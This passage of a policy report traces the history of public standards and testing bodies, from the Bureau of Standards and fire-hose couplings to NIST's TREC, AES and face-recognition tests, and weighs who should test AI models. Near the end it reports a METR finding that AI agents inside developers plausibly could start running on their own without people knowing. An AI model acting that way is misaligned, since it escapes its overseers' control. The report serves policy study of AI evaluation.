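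Surveyors had also found serious discrepancies between metric standards of length in 1867, and the metre in the French archives did not match its definition as a fraction of the earth's circumference. In 1875, 17 countries agreed to support a permanent bureau near Paris to keep a new standard metre and kilogram. Instrument makers did not finish the new standards until 1889.

A factory can make little use of a unit's definition without a laboratory that can reproduce the unit, and the United States had no such laboratory. According to testimony to Congress in 1900, cited in NIST's official history, electric light companies had agreed to call a certain lamp "2,000 candlepower", although it gave only 400 to 500 by British or German standards. The industry had coordinated on a measurement, but it chose one that exaggerated the brightness of every seller's lamps.

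American firms also struggled to get buyers to believe honest measurements. Germany's national laboratory used an American-made Weston meter for precision work but would not accept the maker's calibration. Manufacturers regularly sent instruments to Germany for recalibration before selling them, even to American customers. They had the skill to build the instruments but lacked an independent body whose certificate buyers would trust. An AI developer is in much the same position if nobody outside the firm believes its safety test.

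Some of the waste came from duplicated research. The physicist Thomas Mendenhall complained in 1887 that learning how storage batteries behave had cost people far more than one thorough public investigation would have.

### The German, British and American laboratories

Germany opened the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt in 1887. Siemens had campaigned for it and gave land worth about half a million marks, or roughly $120,000 at the time. His firm stood to gain more than most from reliable electrical measurement, so the gift fits Olson's prediction that the largest beneficiary pays for a shared good. But the gift covered only about an eighth of the laboratory's $1 million cost, and the state also had to provide about $80,000 a year to run it. Britain followed with its National Physical Laboratory in 1899.

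American scientists had made two similar proposals in 1884, but both failed. A conference of electricians recommended a federal bureau to check electrical instruments, and the National Academy of Sciences proposed a Department of Science with a physical laboratory. The academy's committee promised that the department would not do work that private researchers could do equally well. Opponents answered that a federal agency would inevitably compete with universities and keep expanding. Even Charles Peirce, head of the existing Office of Weights and Measures, told Congress that a government bureau should do routine work and could not be expected to do first-rate research.

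The Treasury Secretary, Lyman Gage, tried again in 1900 with a bill drafted by the physicist Samuel Stratton. Their arguments to Congress ran roughly as follows:

- Laboratories and manufacturers had to get accurate standards from abroad or go without.
- More and more sales depended on electrical meters, and errors in them caused injustice and financial loss.
- Germany spent $116,000 a year on its standards bodies, and Britain spent about $62,000. The US office received $10,000.
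- American instrument makers needed the same support as their German and British competitors.

Supporters also credited the Reichsanstalt with Germany's success in exporting instruments, optical glass and dyes. This was the weakest part of their case. A measurement laboratory may well have helped the makers of precision instruments, but it can hardly explain the dye industry's success, and nobody had estimated what German exports would have been without it.

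Members of Congress worried mostly about cost. One asked whether the new director should earn $6,000 a year, only $2,000 less than Gage. Gage replied that "almost anybody will do for the Secretary of the Treasury" but that the bureau needed a scientist whom other scientists respected. The Senate cut the salary to $5,000 and removed 8 of the 21 proposed posts. The bill's sponsor in the House, James Southard, persuaded his committee by arguing that fees would largely repay the bureau's expenses. The fees never did, although they exceeded $6 million a year by the 1960s.

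Congress created the National Bureau of Standards in March 1901. It could test, calibrate and do research, but not regulate. This limit may have helped the bill pass, since some people, according to NIST, disliked the idea of the federal government imposing standards on industry. The Bureau served governments for free and charged firms and universities.

NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards* reports that by about 1904 the bureau was carrying out eight times as many tests as the old office could. Much of its early equipment came from Germany, and it still had German laboratories recheck its standard resistors.

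The bureau also asked manufacturers for samples of their 16-candlepower light bulbs. The samples ranged from 15.4 to 17.6 candlepower and averaged 16.48, about 3% too high. They were this close because the makers had been comparing their bulbs with lamps that the Reichsanstalt had rated, so German public money had already improved American products. But the manufacturers had carefully rated these samples before sending them in, and when the bureau later tested ordinary commercial bulbs, it found wide variations. A tester of AI models could be misled in the same way if the developer chooses which version to submit.

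Government purchasing soon made such tests matter in practice. In its early years, the bureau spent much of its time on specifications for things the government bought, including light bulbs, although Gage's letter to Congress had not mentioned such specifications.

### The fire hoses that did not fit

On 7 February 1904, a fire broke out in a warehouse in Baltimore. Fire companies arrived by train from Washington, Philadelphia, New York and other cities, but many could not attach their hoses to Baltimore's hydrants because the screw threads differed. The fire burned for 30 hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings, though the city did not run short of water. Incompatible couplings clearly made the fire worse, but no one can say how many buildings would have survived with matching threads.

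Manufacturers had caused part of the problem deliberately. Seck and Evans (2004) explain in *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* that each hydrant maker patented its own design, including the thread, which protected it from competition. A city that had bought one maker's hydrants had a reason to keep buying them. This mainly hurt neighbouring cities' fire companies and the victims of rare, very large fires.

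Standardizing hose couplings required no new science. The Bureau of Standards' *National Standard Hose Couplings and Fittings for Public Fire Service* (1914) traces the effort back to the Boston fire of 1872. The national association of fire engineers adopted a standard of 8 threads to the inch in 1875 and confirmed it in 1876. It switched to 6 in 1879 and to 7½ in 1891. Most of these votes were unanimous, but members ignored the standards once they got home. In 1890 a speaker told them that the choice of thread mattered far less than everyone using the same one.

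Two months after the Baltimore fire, a shipping company asked the federal government to intervene because its ships had to carry five different hose connections for the ports they visited. The Bureau of Standards surveyed fire departments and collected more than 600 sizes and variations of coupling. That autumn, the bureau's staff tried to put out a small fire on the grounds and found that the hoses from two of its buildings would not connect.

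The bureau thought 6 threads to the inch would be mechanically best, but in May 1905 the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, chose 7½. That standard was much cheaper to adopt than 6 threads, because most cities used 7, 7½ or 8 and a workman with an adjustable cutting tool could modify more than 70% of existing couplings to fit it.

Even so, cities adopted the standard slowly. By 1914, no organisation had refused to approve it, but only 287 of about 8,000 cities and towns complied with it, less than 4%. The number reached 390 in 1917 and 700 in 1924. In 2004, a century after the fire, Seck and Evans found fully standard hydrants in only 18 of the 48 largest US cities, although about 40 had the standard thread on the smaller hose outlets.

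Cost was a manageable obstacle. St. Louis paid $2.82 each to convert more than 11,000 hydrant outlets, about $31,000 in total, plus a dollar for every hose coupling. The greater obstacle was that a city gained little by converting unless its neighbours did too, so adoption spread in clusters. East St. Louis followed St. Louis, and three cities next to Springfield, Massachusetts, converted after Springfield did. This was a coordination problem, in the terms used earlier, and publishing a specification did not solve it.

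Many cities carried adaptors instead, which was cheaper. Fire crews near the Maryland–Washington border still carried them in 2004. The low adoption figures therefore exaggerate the remaining danger, but adaptors are not a complete substitute for standard couplings. When fire swept the hills of Oakland, California, in 1991, visiting crews with standard 2½-inch couplings could not connect to the city's 3-inch hydrants. The fire killed 25 people, and Oakland then replaced its hydrants.

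### Delay, disaster and work done in advance

These efforts took a long time. Twenty-two years passed between the *Helen McGregor* explosion and an effective inspection law, and 17 between the first proposals for a US standards bureau and its creation. Fire engineers first called for a common hose coupling 32 years before the standard of 1905. Most AI tests would not stay useful for that long.

Disasters prompted most of the decisions, though fear of falling behind Germany prompted those on electrical units. What people could do after a disaster depended on what they already knew. In 1824, Congress had no research to draw on and did nothing. After the Baltimore fire, the fire protection association could start from the 1891 specification and had a standard within 15 months. This is a reason to pay for evaluation research before an AI accident creates demand for it.

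Private bodies did much of the work in all three cases. The Treasury had no suitable laboratory, so it hired the Franklin Institute. The encyclopedia entry *Franklin Institute* records that the institute later looked for a standard American screw thread and tested electrical generators. Engineers' societies and fire insurers wrote or promoted the boiler and hose standards. These groups usually lacked money for research with no single beneficiary, or the power to make anyone comply, and governments were most useful when they supplied one of these.

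Drawing lessons from these cases is risky because successful institutions survive to publish their own histories, and failed ones seldom have anyone to write about them. NIST's history, for example, presents the bureau's founding as overdue. But some failures appear in the same histories, and they suggest that public money often achieved little. The inspectors of 1838 took fees for 14 years without measurably reducing explosions, and a National Board of Health lasted only from 1879 to 1883.

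The Office of Weights and Measures is probably the most useful warning for a funder. It existed for 65 years before the bureau replaced it. In 1870, Congress left it with no money. In 1899, it had a staff of seven and no suitable instrument for comparing lengths of a metre or less, and the sets of standards it had sent to the states were mostly unused. Its staff answered more than a thousand requests in its last full year, so a funder who counted only its output might have thought it was doing well, even though electrical manufacturers were still sending their instruments to Germany.

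## What government tests did for speech recognition, search, encryption and face recognition

The Bureau of Standards became NIST in 1988, and by then its staff were testing software as well as lamps and meters. Their tests of speech recognition, search, encryption and face recognition are the closest precedents for public spending on AI evaluation. NIST also paid economists to estimate what some of these programmes were worth.

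### Infratechnology

Tassey (2008), in *Modeling and Measuring the Economic Roles of Technology Infrastructure*, calls what NIST supplies "infratechnology". The term covers measurement and test methods, scientific and engineering data, quality control techniques and the technical basis for interface standards. Competing firms all use these to develop their own products.

He models the growth of a firm's private technical knowledge as

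ΔK = η × e^(−N/R) × R^λ

where R is the firm's research spending, N is the basic technology the industry must develop before anyone can sell anything, and λ determines how quickly extra spending pays off. The efficiency of research, η, depends on the industry's infratechnology, and every firm in the industry shares it. A test method that raises η by 5% therefore gives each firm 5% more knowledge for the same spending. Each firm gets that gain whoever pays for the method, so each can leave the cost to the others.

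*Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* (Tassey, 2005) lists four causes of underinvestment, which are spillovers, complexity, timing, and economies of scale and scope. Economies of scale matter a good deal for testing, because a set of recordings that can test one speech recognition system can test 50 at little extra cost.

Tassey treats η as constant over the life of a technology, arguing that industries rarely change their standards. That is reasonable for the ohm but not for AI test questions, which can stop being useful within months. He also acknowledges that the data needed to estimate such a model are hard to collect, so agencies rely instead on studies of single programmes.

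### The common-task method in speech recognition

Speech recognition already had a poor reputation when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded a large programme in it from 1971 to 1976. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had written in 1969 that the field attracted money through glamour and deceit. The programme's best system, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, understood about 95% of its test sentences. But the teams had tested their systems on different tasks with different grammars, so nobody could say how much better Harpy was than the others.

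When DARPA returned to the subject in the 1980s, it brought in the Bureau of Standards to run the tests. Researchers now call their approach the common-task method. In the Resource Management tests, which began in 1987, it worked like this:

1. Everyone worked on the same task, which was to transcribe spoken questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.
2. Texas Instruments recorded 160 people reading about 21,000 sentences. Every team received the same recordings and transcripts to train its system.
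3. For each test, the Bureau sent out new recordings without transcripts. The teams ran their systems and returned the output.
4. The Bureau's software compared the output with the correct transcripts and counted the errors. Teams could use the same software at home.
5. The teams met, saw one another's scores and explained their methods. Old test recordings became practice material, and the next test used fresh ones.

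The score was the word error rate:

error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

If the speaker says "show the ships in the gulf" and the system writes "show ships in the golf now", it has dropped a word, changed one and added one. That makes three errors in six words, or 50%.

Giving every team the same test conditions mattered as much as hiding the transcripts. Carnegie Mellon's SPHINX system got 96% of words right when the grammar allowed about 20 likely next words, but only 71% when any of 997 words could come next. A team free to choose its own grammar could have reported either figure.

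Error rates fell steadily on this and later speech tasks, but DARPA also funded many of the teams, so nobody can separate the effect of the tests from that of the funding. In *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (1996), the speech researchers Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan argued that pressure to improve on last year's score discourages people from trying promising new methods, which often score worse at first.

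### TREC

Before 1991, the largest test collection in common use among search researchers held about 12,000 documents, far fewer than real search systems had to handle. DARPA paid Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, to build a much larger collection for its own programme, and she persuaded DARPA to let others use it. In 1992 NIST held the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), using a collection of about 750,000 documents.

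Because no one can read 750,000 documents to find the ones that answer a question, NIST collects the documents that each team's system ranks highest, and human assessors judge only those. The judgments are made after the systems have run, so no team can train on them beforehand. But a later system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that all the earlier ones missed.

*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) cites a study by a team that tested each year's improvements on the original 1992 collection. The team's search results improved by 20% to 25% a year on average up to 1997. Because the test stayed the same, this is good evidence of real progress, though it doesn't show how fast search would have improved without TREC.

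The benefits also reached people who had paid nothing. NIST released its test materials and papers to non-participants some months after each workshop. Eric Brewer, a professor at Berkeley, based the Inktomi search engine on a formula from a TREC paper. Hal Varian, by then Google's chief economist, said that TREC had revitalised search research but had less influence on web search after the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up with the size of the web.

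TREC cost $29.0 million from 1991 to 2009, in 2009 dollars. NIST paid $11.2 million, DARPA $5.9 million, other agencies (including intelligence agencies) $10.1 million, and organisations outside government $1.9 million. The study's text once gives the total as $41.7 million, but its table adds up to $29.0 million, and Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) also put public support at about $29 million. Attending the workshops cost participants another $1.0 million.

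Survey respondents at US organisations put their benefits at $105.1 million. To allow for timing, the study discounts costs and benefits by 7% a year back to 1991:

benefit-cost ratio = $53.3 million / $15.9 million ≈ 3.35

It also estimates benefits for organisations that did not answer, assuming they gained as much per research dollar as those that did. Including these benefits raises the ratio to 5.07.

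### How the TREC survey put a price on a free service

Researchers had trouble saying what they would have done without TREC, so the survey used a bidding game. It asked whether TREC had been worth at least $Y to the respondent's organisation, then raised or lowered the figure according to the answer. The formula was

Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

M is the yearly fee for joining a data consortium, about $200,000 for a company. N is the number of staff who work on search research, R is the share of them the respondent can speak for, and V is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000. X is the number of years the organisation has used TREC. P starts at 50% and changes as the game goes on.

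A respondent answering for all ten researchers at a company that has used TREC for ten years is first asked about $9.3 million. The next offer is $12.2 million after a yes and $5.7 million after a no. The lowest offer is $2 million. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the opening figure can influence the final answer. Because the steps are so large, one hesitant reply from a ten-person team could change the total by several million dollars.

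The total also depends on few respondents. Companies accounted for $90.2 million of the $105.1 million, but only 28 respondents worked for them. Their reported benefits jumped from $3.3 million in 1997 to $8.6 million in 1998, which suggests that one or two large firms dominate the figures. Universities and government laboratories reported only $14.8 million, about half the programme's cost.

Rowe and colleagues looked for respondents partly through TREC's own mailing list, so people who valued the programme were more likely to answer. On the other hand, the ratio leaves out the benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents' estimates imply that, without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours on web searches between 1999 and 2009. Rowe and colleagues sensibly left this figure out of the ratio, because it rests on researchers' guesses about how much faster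 search had become and how much of that was due to TREC.

The comparison also assumes that nobody else would have set up anything like TREC in 18 years, although the authors say that another agency might eventually have done so. If one had started an equivalent programme in 1997, with the same yearly costs and benefits from then on, NIST could take credit only for the years up to 1996. Discounted benefits for those years were $10.7 million and costs were $5.8 million, which lowers the ratio to 1.8 and the net benefit from $37.4 million to $4.9 million. This one assumption therefore accounts for most of the programme's estimated value.

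### DES, AES and distrust of the standard-setter

An encryption standard specifies a method for scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and software makers need to use the same method, and few of them can judge for themselves whether it is safe.

In 1977 the Bureau of Standards adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed. The National Security Agency (NSA), whose job includes breaking codes, had worked closely with IBM and reportedly made unexplained changes to the tables DES uses to scramble data. Many companies suspected a back door. Cryptographers later learned that the tables protected DES against a type of attack that IBM and the NSA had understood before outsiders did. The suspicion was therefore at least partly wrong, but outsiders could not have known that in 1977.

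The real weakness of DES was its 56-bit key, which has about 72 quadrillion possible values. In 1999 a team using almost 100,000 computers found a DES key in about 22 hours. At the same speed, finding a 128-bit key would take roughly 12 billion billion years.

NIST chose the replacement through a public competition, described in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018). In September 1997 it invited designs from anywhere in the world, provided the winner would be royalty-free. It received 21 and accepted 15, from designers in 12 countries. Cryptographers attacked the designs at open conferences and in published comments, and NIST tested their speed. NIST narrowed the field to five and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgian researchers. It rated three other finalists higher for security margin, but Rijndael was fast,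 needed little memory and was secure enough.

Through its contest to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, NIST got firms to supply a public good without paying them. IBM, RSA, NTT and Deutsche Telekom submitted designs, and rival teams looked for flaws in each other's work. Winning brought prestige, which a company can turn into sales. A funder of AI evaluation might also use a contest to get several designs for one test, provided that competitors trust the judge.

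### The back door in Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST put that trust at risk with a different standard. In 2006 it published four methods for generating the random numbers that software uses to make its keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was slow and used two constants, P and Q, whose origin NIST did not explain.

P and Q are points on a curve, and the method multiplies them by a secret number s. It uses s × Q to produce its output and s × P to produce the next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the constants knows a number d for which P = d × Q. Then

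s × P = s × d × Q = d × (s × Q)

so that person can work out the next secret from the output, and after that every "random" number that follows. The method discards a few bits of each output, but an attacker can try all the possibilities quickly. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this danger in 2007. They could not tell whether anyone actually knew d.

NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG in its standard for another six years. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard. NIST then told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and withdrew it in 2014. Outside experts who reviewed the affair advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it would depend less on the NSA.

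NIST ran the AES contest, one of the most trusted processes in computing, and a few years later standardized Dual_EC_DRBG through one of the least trusted. In the AES contest, outsiders could see every design and the reasons for the choice. For Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST relied on the NSA, which knew far more than NIST's staff and had its own interests. When a public body writes a test for AI models, the developers of those models will often also know far more than its staff and have their own interests.

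### What the AES estimate includes

NIST's AES programme cost about $2.6 million a year, or roughly $57 million from 1996 to 2017. According to CyberScoop's *NIST estimates $250 billion economic impact from its encryption standard*, the estimate of its benefits is based on what it would have cost industry to develop and adopt a strong successor to DES without NIST's help.

The study estimates a benefit-to-cost ratio of 29 to 1 for the 74 survey respondents who reported measurable benefits. Extending the results to all 169 respondents gives 70 to 1, and extending them to large parts of the US economy gives 1,976 to 1. The headline figure of $250 billion corresponds to this last ratio.

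The study gives the net benefit to the 74 respondents, $844.5 million, as a 1996 value and the other totals as 2017 values. At the study's 7% discount rate, $844.5 million in 1996 is equivalent to about $3.5 billion in 2017. So only about 1.4% of the $250 billion comes from benefits that respondents reported, and the rest is extrapolated.

Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, doubts the no-programme case because he thinks people would have used other algorithms if AES had not existed. He helped design Twofish, one of the finalists, so he knew the alternatives well. Several were available in the mid-1990s, and many organisations were using "triple DES", which applies DES three times. Leech and colleagues found that few respondents had wanted anything stronger. They answer that before AES there was a confusing mixture of incompatible ciphers, none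 of which had established itself as clearly better. Schneier still agrees that the benefits of a common, trusted standard exceed its costs by orders of magnitude.

### How far to trust the ratios

| Estimate | Benefit-cost ratio | Share of the benefits that could be imaginary before costs exceed them |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, as respondents reported | 3.35 | 70% |
| TREC, extrapolated | 5.07 | 80% |
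| AES, 74 respondents | 29 | 97% |
| AES, 169 respondents | 70 | 99% |
| AES, much of the US economy | 1,976 | More than 99.9% |
| Other NIST infratechnology programmes | 3 to 113 | 67% to 99% |

NIST commissioned both studies. RTI International, a research institute, prepared the TREC study for Tassey, and one of its authors, Albert Link, had been publishing with Tassey since 1987. Leech had also co-written NIST's 2001 study of DES. These ties don't mean that the researchers shaded their results, and both reports explain their methods in enough detail for others to criticise them. But an agency that needs money from Congress has little reason to commission a study of a programme it suspects of failing. For the 12 comparable programmes that Leech and colleagues cite, net benefits ranged from $3.5 million to $773 million. The absence of any losses probably reflects how NIST picks programmes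 to study.

The last column of the table is more useful to a funder than the ratios. If 90% of the benefits that the 74 AES respondents reported would have happened anyway with another cipher, the programme still returned nearly three dollars for every dollar spent. TREC has much less room for error. Both programmes were probably worth their cost, but the evidence is too weak to rank them or to support a claim that a new AI test would return 29 to 1. The ratios are also averages over a whole programme, so they don't show a funder considering a bigger budget what the next dollar would achieve.

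### Face recognition

NIST tests face recognition software on photographs that it can't hand out, such as police mugshots and pictures from visa applications. Developers send NIST their finished software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, so developers never see the test photographs and don't have to share their source code.

US government tests measured how often face recognition software failed to match two pictures of the same person when it was set to wrongly match only 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers. The best systems failed 79% of the time in 1993, 20% in 2002, 1% in 2006 and 0.3% in 2010. Part of the improvement came from better photographs. When NIST tested searches of very large mugshot databases, the best software failed to find the right person 4% of the time in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018.

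NIST credited most of the recent gains to neural networks, which researchers elsewhere had developed for other purposes. Its tests supplied a credible comparison, so an unknown firm could prove that its software worked, and an agency choosing a supplier did not have to rely on sales brochures.

The tests also uncovered racial gaps in face recognition error rates, which sellers had little reason to publicise. In December 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST reported tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. Many algorithms wrongly matched two people 10 to 100 times as often when both were Asian or African American as when both were white. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, and some of the most accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable gap at all,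 so buyers could avoid much of the problem by choosing carefully.

The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru raised the issue before NIST did. In 2018 they used 1,270 images to test three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Their study was cheap and attracted wide attention, but measuring the gaps in recognition software from nearly 100 developers required the government's much larger collection of photographs.

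### A vulnerability list with one payer

Shared infrastructure can also fail after people have come to depend on it. Since 1999 the nonprofit MITRE has run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. This lets a security firm in Japan and a hospital in Ohio be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The list is free for anyone to use and gained about 40,000 entries in 2024.

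On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that its government contract would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. By then some board members had announced a foundation to take over the programme. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May.

Software companies gain a great deal from the list and could easily afford to run it. They do pay for part of it, as more than 400 organisations, many of them software makers, assign numbers and write entries for flaws, mostly in their own products. But they had left one government contract to fund the central register, much as the smaller firms in the five-firm example leave the largest to pay. Under CISA's plan of September 2025, which rejected privatisation and kept the agency in charge, the list still depends mainly on one payer, although CISA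 said it would look into other sources of funding.

It would be safer for the list to have several funders, or a contract that requires a year's notice before it ends. Rival lists would not remove the risk, because a second numbering system would undo much of the benefit of having a single one.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies some of these methods to current AI models. Its short road map (NIST, 2026) describes two kinds of participants. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit AI models, which NIST tests in a closed environment so that the data can't leak into training. NIST publishes each model's scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a leaderboard.

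| Test | What participants get beforehand | What stays hidden | Where the software runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, from 1987 | Training recordings with transcripts | Transcripts of the test recordings, until scoring | The team's computers |
| TREC | Documents, then questions | Nothing, because assessors judge the answers afterwards | The team's computers |
| Face recognition | Technical rules for submitting software | All the test photographs | NIST's computers |
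| AITE | A description of the task | All the test data | NIST's closed environment |

AITE is most like the face recognition tests. Its new element is that outsiders provide the data for their own benefit. A hospital that contributes scans, for example, would learn how well leading models read them, and other hospitals could look up the scores. NIST thus avoids paying for every dataset, but it may end up with the tasks that data owners care about rather than those that matter most to the public.

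AITE's closed design has two weaknesses that the speech tests and TREC did not share. First, its data remain sealed, whereas those earlier programs produced training data and old test sets that any researcher could reuse. Outsiders therefore can't check AITE's data for faults like those in FrontierMath. Second, AITE depends on developers' willingness to submit their models. Face recognition companies submitted finished software because government agencies were important customers, but frontier developers guard their models more closely and may not want to put a copy on someone else's computers.

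Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes AITE as focused on safety analysis, but the road map mentions only performance, and NIST says the first three tasks involve analysing images. Good performance tests can help with safety, for example by showing a hospital how often a model misreads scans. But testing for dangerous abilities is a different kind of work. Within the US government, it is mainly the responsibility of a separate centre at NIST, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when AITE began.

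AITE began with three tests and the results of a single model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests in four phases, but the road map has no dates or budget. According to the road map, the pace will depend on NIST's capacity and on how many people take part. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add.

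## Choosing who should do the testing: firms, nonprofits, paid auditors, insurers or the state

NIST and most other outside testers can test only the models that developers agree to submit. A funder therefore needs a tester with enough access to the model, as well as the skill to run the test and a reputation that makes people believe the result. The candidates are the developers themselves, nonprofit evaluators, paid auditors, insurers, and government institutes such as AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States.

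### Strengths and weaknesses of the five

The entries below are rough judgements, and individual organisations depart from them.

| Tester | Expertise | Access to models | Independence from developers | Access to classified information | Stable money | Willingness to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High | Full | None | Little | Yes, while sales last | Selective |
| Nonprofit evaluator | High, but few people | Whatever the developer allows | Good on money, weaker on access | Little | Depends on donors | High, subject to redactions |
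| Paid auditor | Better on procedures than on models | Set by contract | Weak if the client chooses and pays | Little | Yes, once buyers or laws demand audits | Usually up to the client |
| Insurer | Good on frequent losses, poor on new risks | Can demand it before giving cover | Fairly good, since its mistakes cost it money | Little | Yes, from premiums | Low, unless insurers publish jointly |
| Government institute | Depends on what it can pay | Voluntary unless a law compels it | Good, though politicians may interfere | Yes | Depends on budgets | Mixed |

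Outside testers' access to models has become more important as developers use their models internally for longer before release. Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is a third-party evaluator that wants deeper access, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

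A tester can also lose its independence without taking a developer's money, because it still needs the developer's permission to test its models, which foundation funding can't replace. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state assembly member, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

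### Sorting two tests

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, proposes that a government first identify which organisations can develop a given test, then decide which of those are most suitable. The abstract mentions nine criteria, but the memo describes eight. The worked examples also take into account how uncertain the risk is and how standardised its tests are.

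The memo's examples all concern weapons or hacking. The table applies its eight criteria to the uplift trial, using only public information about biology, and to a more ordinary test that counts the errors an airline's chatbot makes with customers.

| Criterion | Biological uplift trial | Customer-service errors |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Rare | Common within the airline |
| Classified information | Probably not needed | Not needed |
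| Urgency | High if no good test exists | Low |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Weak, because outsiders bear most of it | Strong, because the airline bears much of it |
| Access to the model | Ordinary use is enough, unless the developer will release the model's code and weights | Ordinary use |
| Cost | Moderate | Low |
| Skill in test methods | Trial design and statistics | Basic sampling |
| Ease of checking that the test works | Moderate, if the tester documents it well | High |

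Many organisations could develop the chatbot test. Suppose the airline reads 1,000 conversations and finds errors in 30. That is an error rate of 3%, with a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point either way. If the chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a month and each error costs $20 to fix, errors cost about $120,000 a month, so the airline has plenty of reason to pay for the test itself.

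Companies already sell more elaborate versions of this testing. Schellman (2026), an auditing firm, describes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, which involves thousands of hostile test scenarios and new tests every quarter. Schellman collects the audit evidence, while the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The source is a press release and shows only that the service exists. Still, because companies already sell it, a foundation would need a special reason to subsidise it.

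For the uplift trial, the second step matters more. It involves judging who would be quickest or most efficient, who is independent enough given the stakes, and whether a public body could detect a test that doesn't work if the tester's interests differ from the public's. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that governments should fund several third parties, and perhaps also require developers to build tests that others can verify. Several teams are useful because nobody is sure which routes to a weapon matter most.

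They assume that such a study would be fairly cheap. That may be optimistic, since the 800-person version of the trial would cost $400,000 in volunteers' fees alone, at $500 each.

Testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon might require classified information and deep access to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues think government institutes should develop that test themselves, so one risk may need different testers for different tests. They also warn against relying on government alone, because if an institute lost its budget, nobody would be there to take over.

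### Developers that pool their money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In October 2023 the forum and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers. The forum has also published briefs on how to design and report safety evaluations. In March 2025 its members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

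The briefs are a public good, but the shared information is a club good, so a developer can tell its rivals about a weakness without telling attackers or the press.

The forum's fund shows that rival developers will pay for some common work, but it started with only $10 million, part of which came from philanthropists. By comparison, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, wants $13 million to support 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The developers may spend far more on shared methods outside the forum.

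The forum is better suited to working on shared technical problems than to judging its members. Its members know which problems they have in common and can compare notes on faulty tests. But outsiders would have little reason to trust its verdict on a member, because the members fund and govern it.

### Nonprofits that refuse developers' money

METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It does, however, use the developers' models extensively for free.

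Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Barnes, who runs METR, says it has to compete directly with AI developers for staff. Part of any new grant would therefore go toward matching developers' salaries.

Other nonprofits set different limits on whose money they accept. AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies and from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if more firms bought audits. Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of philanthropic money depends on two AI companies going public.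 If so, a fall in AI share prices could hurt evaluators as well as developers, even if no developer pays an evaluator directly.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

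METR's record is some evidence against the charge of bias. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the AI research section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a survey of how people used the model, partly because the sample was too small. Anthropic still gave METR wider access five months later. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study reached a conclusion that none of the four companies would have wanted, which was that AI agents inside them plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people knowing. But the objection about authority stands, because METR cannot make anyone act on the criticism it publishes.

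### Evaluators inside the developer

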